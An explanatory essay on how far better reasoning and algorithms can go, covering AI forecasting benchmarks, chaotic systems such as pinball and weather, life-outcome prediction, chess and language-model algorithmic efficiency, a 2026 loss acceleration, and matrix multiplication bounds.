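AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had earlier projected parity for November. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

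The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute had to compare people and machines on different questions and adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that this compared improving machines with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats.

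Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts against market prices. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were less accurate than the price and none was demonstrably more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the ten-day-old price would have scored 70.9. A system can therefore score well on these questions by making sensible use of other people's reasoning, without working out the answer from the news.

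Metaculus, a forecasting platform, allows a cleaner comparison because its professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual people still held the top four places in the summer.

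AI forecasters do better on some subjects than others. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One such surprise would be little evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias that better reasoning might remove.

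### Twelve bounces of a pinball

For some questions, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the starting measurements. Suppose a pinball bounces between round posts, and each bounce multiplies any error in its predicted position by ten. To predict the ball's position to within a centimetre after three bounces, a forecaster must know its starting position to within a hundredth of a millimetre. Each further bounce requires one more correct digit of the starting position, and a forecaster who lacks that digit can't get it by thinking harder about the bounces. Systems in which small errors grow exponentially are called chaotic.

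Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates a more realistic rate of error growth for three posts with a radius of 2 centimetres, set at least 5 centimetres apart. A ball that arrives slightly off course hits a different part of the curved post, where the angle of the surface differs by at least the error divided by the radius. The bounce doubles that difference in angle, so by the time the ball has travelled 5 centimetres to the next post, the error is at least 2 × 5 ÷ 2 = 5 times as large.

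An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, which is enough to make the ball miss a post. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre lets a forecaster predict about three bounces, and one a thousand times more accurate adds only about four more.

Heninger's limit of 12 predictable bounces for any intelligence is too strict, because it assumes that nothing can measure the ball's position more finely than an atom's width. Quantum mechanics would allow measurements of a heavy steel ball down to roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But this ten-million-fold improvement would add only about ten bounces, and air currents and rough surfaces would spoil the prediction much sooner. His main point still holds, because the number of predictable bounces grows extremely slowly as measurements improve.

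### Weather beyond two weeks

Meteorologists have traditionally put the limit on day-by-day weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though people often credit Edward Lorenz, who made the "butterfly effect" famous. Charney's group extrapolated the limit from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

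Lorenz argued in 1969 for a stricter limit than the one in pinball. Errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storms, and then spread to the larger scales. Each improvement in detail therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first improvement added seven days and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed 14 days, however many improvements were made.

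Vonich and Hakim challenged this limit with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model. They started with the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere on a given day in 2020, ran a forecast and compared it with what happened. They then calculated how to change each starting number to reduce the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and ran the forecast again. After hundreds of rounds, the squared error at ten days was on average 86% lower. All 732 forecasts improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, though only for large-scale weather patterns. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in estimating the atmosphere's state.

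This method requires data on the later weather, so nobody can yet use it to forecast. The results are also hard to interpret. Small changes have large effects in a chaotic model, so someone who knows the outcome can choose changes that produce it, even if they partly cancel the model's own errors. Vonich and Hakim tested for this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Some of the adjustment therefore seems to correct real errors in the starting conditions, but much of it probably helps only GraphCast. Adding the average adjustment to every forecast, which wouldn't require knowing the future, reduced the error by only 1% to 2%.

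The study casts some doubt on the two-week limit, but it doesn't show that a better reasoner could forecast a month ahead using today's instruments. Better reasoning can help somewhat, because yesterday's winds and pressures constrain today's, so a better analysis can estimate the current atmosphere more accurately from the same readings. If those readings don't contain the necessary detail, more readings are needed.

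### Predicting how children's lives turn out

People's lives are also hard to predict, but the cause is less clear. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when their children were 15. These included the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on nearly 13,000 variables for 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They could see the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

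The best entries explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four inputs. The size of the error also depended much more on the family than on the method, so better methods alone would probably not have helped much.

The outcomes might have been more predictable with better data. In 2024, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues reported interviews with 40 of the families and traced the errors to several sources. The surveys had missed some important facts or measured them too crudely, and better questions could have captured them. Other errors came from events after the last survey. A survey taken when a child was nine couldn't record a parent's death three years later, for example.

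The teams also had only about 2,100 families with known outcomes from which to learn how thousands of facts combine to predict those outcomes. Data on many more families would reduce the resulting error, even without new questions. Lundberg and colleagues still expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with large data sets and complex algorithms. Their interviews make that plausible, but the interviews can't show how much of the remaining 80% to 95% of the variation better data would explain.

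### Steering instead of predicting

A capable mind may not need to predict a chaotic system to get what it wants. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table as much as possible. Some readers objected that this undermines his argument about the limits of intelligence, because predicting something and controlling it are different problems.

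The objection is largely right. Suppose a player could see the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge the ball after every bounce. The error would grow to half a millimetre by the next bounce, and the player could correct it before it grew further. The player could keep the ball between the posts indefinitely, although nobody could have predicted its path from the start.

Steering still takes evidence. If an error grows fivefold with each bounce, cancelling that growth takes at least log₂(5), or about 2.3, bits of new information per bounce. Control theorists have proved a minimum of this kind for simple unstable systems. The player needs a steady supply of rough measurements instead of one impossibly precise measurement at the start.

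Other plans work without prediction or steering. An engineer doesn't need to know the date of the next great storm to build a bridge that will survive it. But a planner does need to predict what will follow from each choice, and AI systems have been weaker at this. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The institute's researchers are using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision. The researchers can reload a saved game, change a single move and see what changes as a result, which nobody can do with an election.

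### What a ceiling would look like

If forecasters were close to the limit of the public evidence, even those using very different methods would arrive at nearly the same probabilities. Events they gave a 30% chance would happen about 30% of the time. Larger models and longer thinking would stop improving their scores, but new information, such as an unpublished opinion poll, would still help. Agreement alone wouldn't show that they were close to the limit, because forecasters who copy the same market price also agree.

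In a chaotic system, the scores would also depend on how far ahead people were forecasting. Better reasoners would do well on near events, but on distant ones they would do no better than if they had simply predicted the long-run average. Each tenfold improvement in measurement would extend the range of useful forecasts by about as much time as the previous one did, or less.

The Fragile Families results fit part of this pattern, since many methods did about equally badly, but nobody has repeated the challenge with far more families. In the Metaculus tournaments, the bots' scores have risen to the professionals' level, and it is too early to tell whether they will stop there. Metaculus reports a margin of error of about 3.6 points for the spring comparison, which used 99 questions. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 1,300 questions. If the bots then led by several points without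 access to better information, the professionals' scores could not have been the ceiling.

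## How far better algorithms cut the computation a task needs

Both chess players can see the whole board, so neither can win by having more evidence. This makes chess a clean test of how much computation better algorithms can save. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish 8, a modern program, could play at the same level on a 100-megahertz 486-DX4 chip, which was already on sale in 1994.

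According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 300-megahertz Pentium II, roughly the standard computer of 1997. Kasparov's peak rating was about 2,850, and a player rated 150 points higher than an opponent takes about 70% of the points in a match. The same post estimates that the computation needed for a given strength of play fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000 over the 23 years to 2020, which means it halved every 2.3 to 3.5 years. The estimated saving may be too high by about a factor of two, because real computers of the 1990s had much less memory than the test allowed.

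Modern programs save computation mostly by judging positions better and abandoning bad lines sooner. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a rating list whose reference computer examines 9.2 million positions a second, less than a twentieth of Deep Blue's rate. The top program on that list was rated 3,745. But programs built around neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than older designs, so some of what programmers have learned since 1997 helps only on fast hardware.

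Some other problems have seen similar gains, but not all. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers ran 2019 programs for solving logic puzzles on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. Both combinations solved about the same number of puzzles, so two decades of better software helped about as much as two decades of better chips. But a 2021 survey of over 100 families of algorithms found that, for problems of moderate size, only 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware, and many had stagnated.

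### Measuring progress in language models

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a score and comparing how much computation each year's methods need to reach it. If one year's method needs 10²⁰ FLOP of training and the next year's needs 5 × 10¹⁹, efficiency has doubled.

Developers seldom retrain old models for such comparisons, so Ho and colleagues estimated the trend statistically from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They used the Chinchilla formula for loss and assumed that each parameter and each token of training text became more useful by a constant percentage every year. Training computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two savings multiply. For example, if the number of parameters needed halves every 24 months and the number of tokens needed halves every 12 months, the computation needed halves every 8 months.

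"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. However, no comparison in the paper's data directly showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and its method couldn't separate better algorithms from better training text. The paper attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data.

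Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested algorithmic improvements by training small models with and without each one. Most saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that all the changes together would reduce computation 21.7-fold, but they reduced it only 7.9-fold because some overlapped.

The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, with transformers, which can compare all the tokens in a passage at once. This advantage grew with scale, as transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better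 way of dividing computation between model size and data, both of which help more in larger runs. The extrapolation is long, since their largest model had 29 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold. They suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think the main value of better methods was to make very large training runs possible.

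| Estimate | Period | Training computation | Gain | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | Many sizes, extrapolated | 22,000-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360-fold | 11 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | 2012–2023 | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 20-fold | 2.5 years |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 44-fold | 13 months |

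The third row suggests that small machines have benefited least from better algorithms, which seems to count against the hardware claim. This is better evidence against a mind on a 286 than against one on a gaming card, because Byrnes's gaming card could do 10¹⁶ FLOP in two minutes but would need about five years to do 1.3 × 10²².

All four rows are also about training, whereas the hardware claim is mainly about running a finished mind. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collects the prices of running models on benchmarks and points out that much of the progress on advanced tests depended on models that cost more to run. Prices are an imperfect guide to computation because they also depend on chip costs and competition.

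### The sudden fall in loss in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen text from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is central to measuring progress because most AI methods use abilities that come from learning to predict text.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the number of equally likely next tokens a model is in effect choosing among shrank by 2% a year at the slower rate and 14% a year at the faster one.

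The chart plots loss against release date, not computation, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from better methods. A rough calculation shows how wide the range of possible shares is. It assumes that the part of the loss that training can remove is inversely proportional to computation to the power 0.1, close to what Gundlach and colleagues measured, and that the computation in OpenAI's training runs grew 4.1-fold in a year, the usual trend for notable models.

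If the removable loss started at 0.5, removing 0.156 of it with unchanged methods would take 42 times as much computation. If OpenAI's training runs grew 4.1-fold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of ten, or about 62% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the removable loss started at 1.0, a 5.5-fold increase in computation would be enough, and better methods would account for only 17% of the gain. If the training runs grew much more than 4.1-fold, the share from better methods could be close to zero in either case.

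In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years. In gw's account, a model from about March 2026 then combined two years of ordinary research, and OpenAI scaled up quickly using computing capacity that had sat unused. This fits with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog of research and computing capacity.

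Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency gains, rather than more computation, account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's sample of test text was small.

Loss also fails to capture many gains in capability. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite a similar loss, because OpenAI had improved the stages after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

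### A hidden saving and a floor

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices, n for each of the n² entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By treating a large matrix as four blocks, each block as four smaller ones, and so on, he reduced the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

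For 10,000-by-10,000 grids, ignoring constant factors, the successive exponents give these totals:

| Method | Exponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Best known in 2025 | 2.371 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| What many researchers expected | 2 | 10⁸ |

OpenAI's AI-generated proof in October showed that matrix multiplication methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 2.25 exist, but it didn't construct one. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave explicit methods. Pass's method combines several polynomial multiplications so that most of the intermediate terms cancel. This leaves a run of zeros in the result, where part of an extra product fits, so c multiplications yield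 c + 2 useful results. Each step saves only a little, but repeating it in more variables multiplies the savings.

Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its constant factors are enormous. If the constant were 10³⁰, the method would beat the schoolbook one only for grids with more than 10⁴⁰ rows. A grid that size would have about as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe. So the table's figure of a billion steps is not a saving anyone can use today.

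In November OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the result also means that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For n = 10,000 that is about 500 million, so no algorithm can cut the schoolbook method's trillion multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000.

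This history shows that a trend can be a poor guide to a limit. The best exponent fell only from 2.376 to 2.371 between 1990 and 2025, and anyone judging by that record would have wrongly concluded that hardly any further savings were possible. Those who expected an exponent of 2 were also wrong, because they overestimated the possible savings.

The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. For n = 1,000,000 samples, computing it directly takes about n² = 10¹² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, which computers use every day, takes about n × log₂ n, or 2 × 10⁷.

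### From single tasks to whole minds

A gaming card performs about 46 million times as many operations per second as a 286 performs additions. If better software kept halving the computation needed for a task every eight months, it would make up for that difference in about 17 years. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for small training runs, it would take about 65 years. Both figures assume that the computation needed doesn't reach a minimum before then.

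A mind also has many parts, and the part that can be improved least can limit the total savings. Suppose 10% of a mind's computation goes into operations that are already near their minimum. If better design cut the other 90% by a factor of a thousand, the total would fall only about tenfold. But a designer may be able to avoid the operations that are hard to improve. The minimum for matrix multiplication applies to exact products of any two matrices, whereas a mind might manage with approximate answers or with matrices that are mostly zeros. Many language models already use only part of their network for each token.

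*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers how far progress could go if AI systems kept designing better AI systems. One of the feedback loops it describes involves only software, including better training algorithms and better use of computation when a model runs. Forethought calls the paper a rough note and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions. That caution is appropriate because, although physics limits how many operations a machine can perform, nobody knows the minimum number that thinking requires.

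Other objections are that researchers might not find the remaining savings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI has already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running short of computation for experiments. This rules out the strongest version of the objection that experiments will hold researchers back, but a shortage could still come later. Progress could also slow if the best new algorithms work only at scales nobody has reached. Gundlach and colleagues add that an algorithm might do worse than its rivals in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers who couldn't run the large test would discard it. These are good reasons to doubt a forecast of rapid progress, but much weaker reasons to doubt the hardware claim, which requires only that an efficient design exists.

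An experiment like the one with old and new puzzle solvers could show how much of OpenAI's recent gain came from better methods. OpenAI could train one model with its 2023 methods and 2026 computing budget, and another with its 2026 methods and 2023 budget, then compare their losses on the same text. Both models would use the same training text, so gains from better data wouldn't be mistaken for gains from better algorithms.

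A more informative test of the hardware claim would fix the machine and let the score vary. Each year, researchers could record the hardest unfamiliar problems that any program can solve at human speed on one gaming graphics card. If that record kept rising, better program design would still be improving what small machines can do. If it levelled off for years while larger machines kept improving, the remaining savings would probably depend on scale, though even a 35-year plateau can end in a month, as one did in matrix multiplication. A proven lower bound on the computation needed would be more decisive, but mathematicians could prove one for matrix multiplication only because they could state the task exactly, and nobody has stated as exactly what a human-level mind must do.
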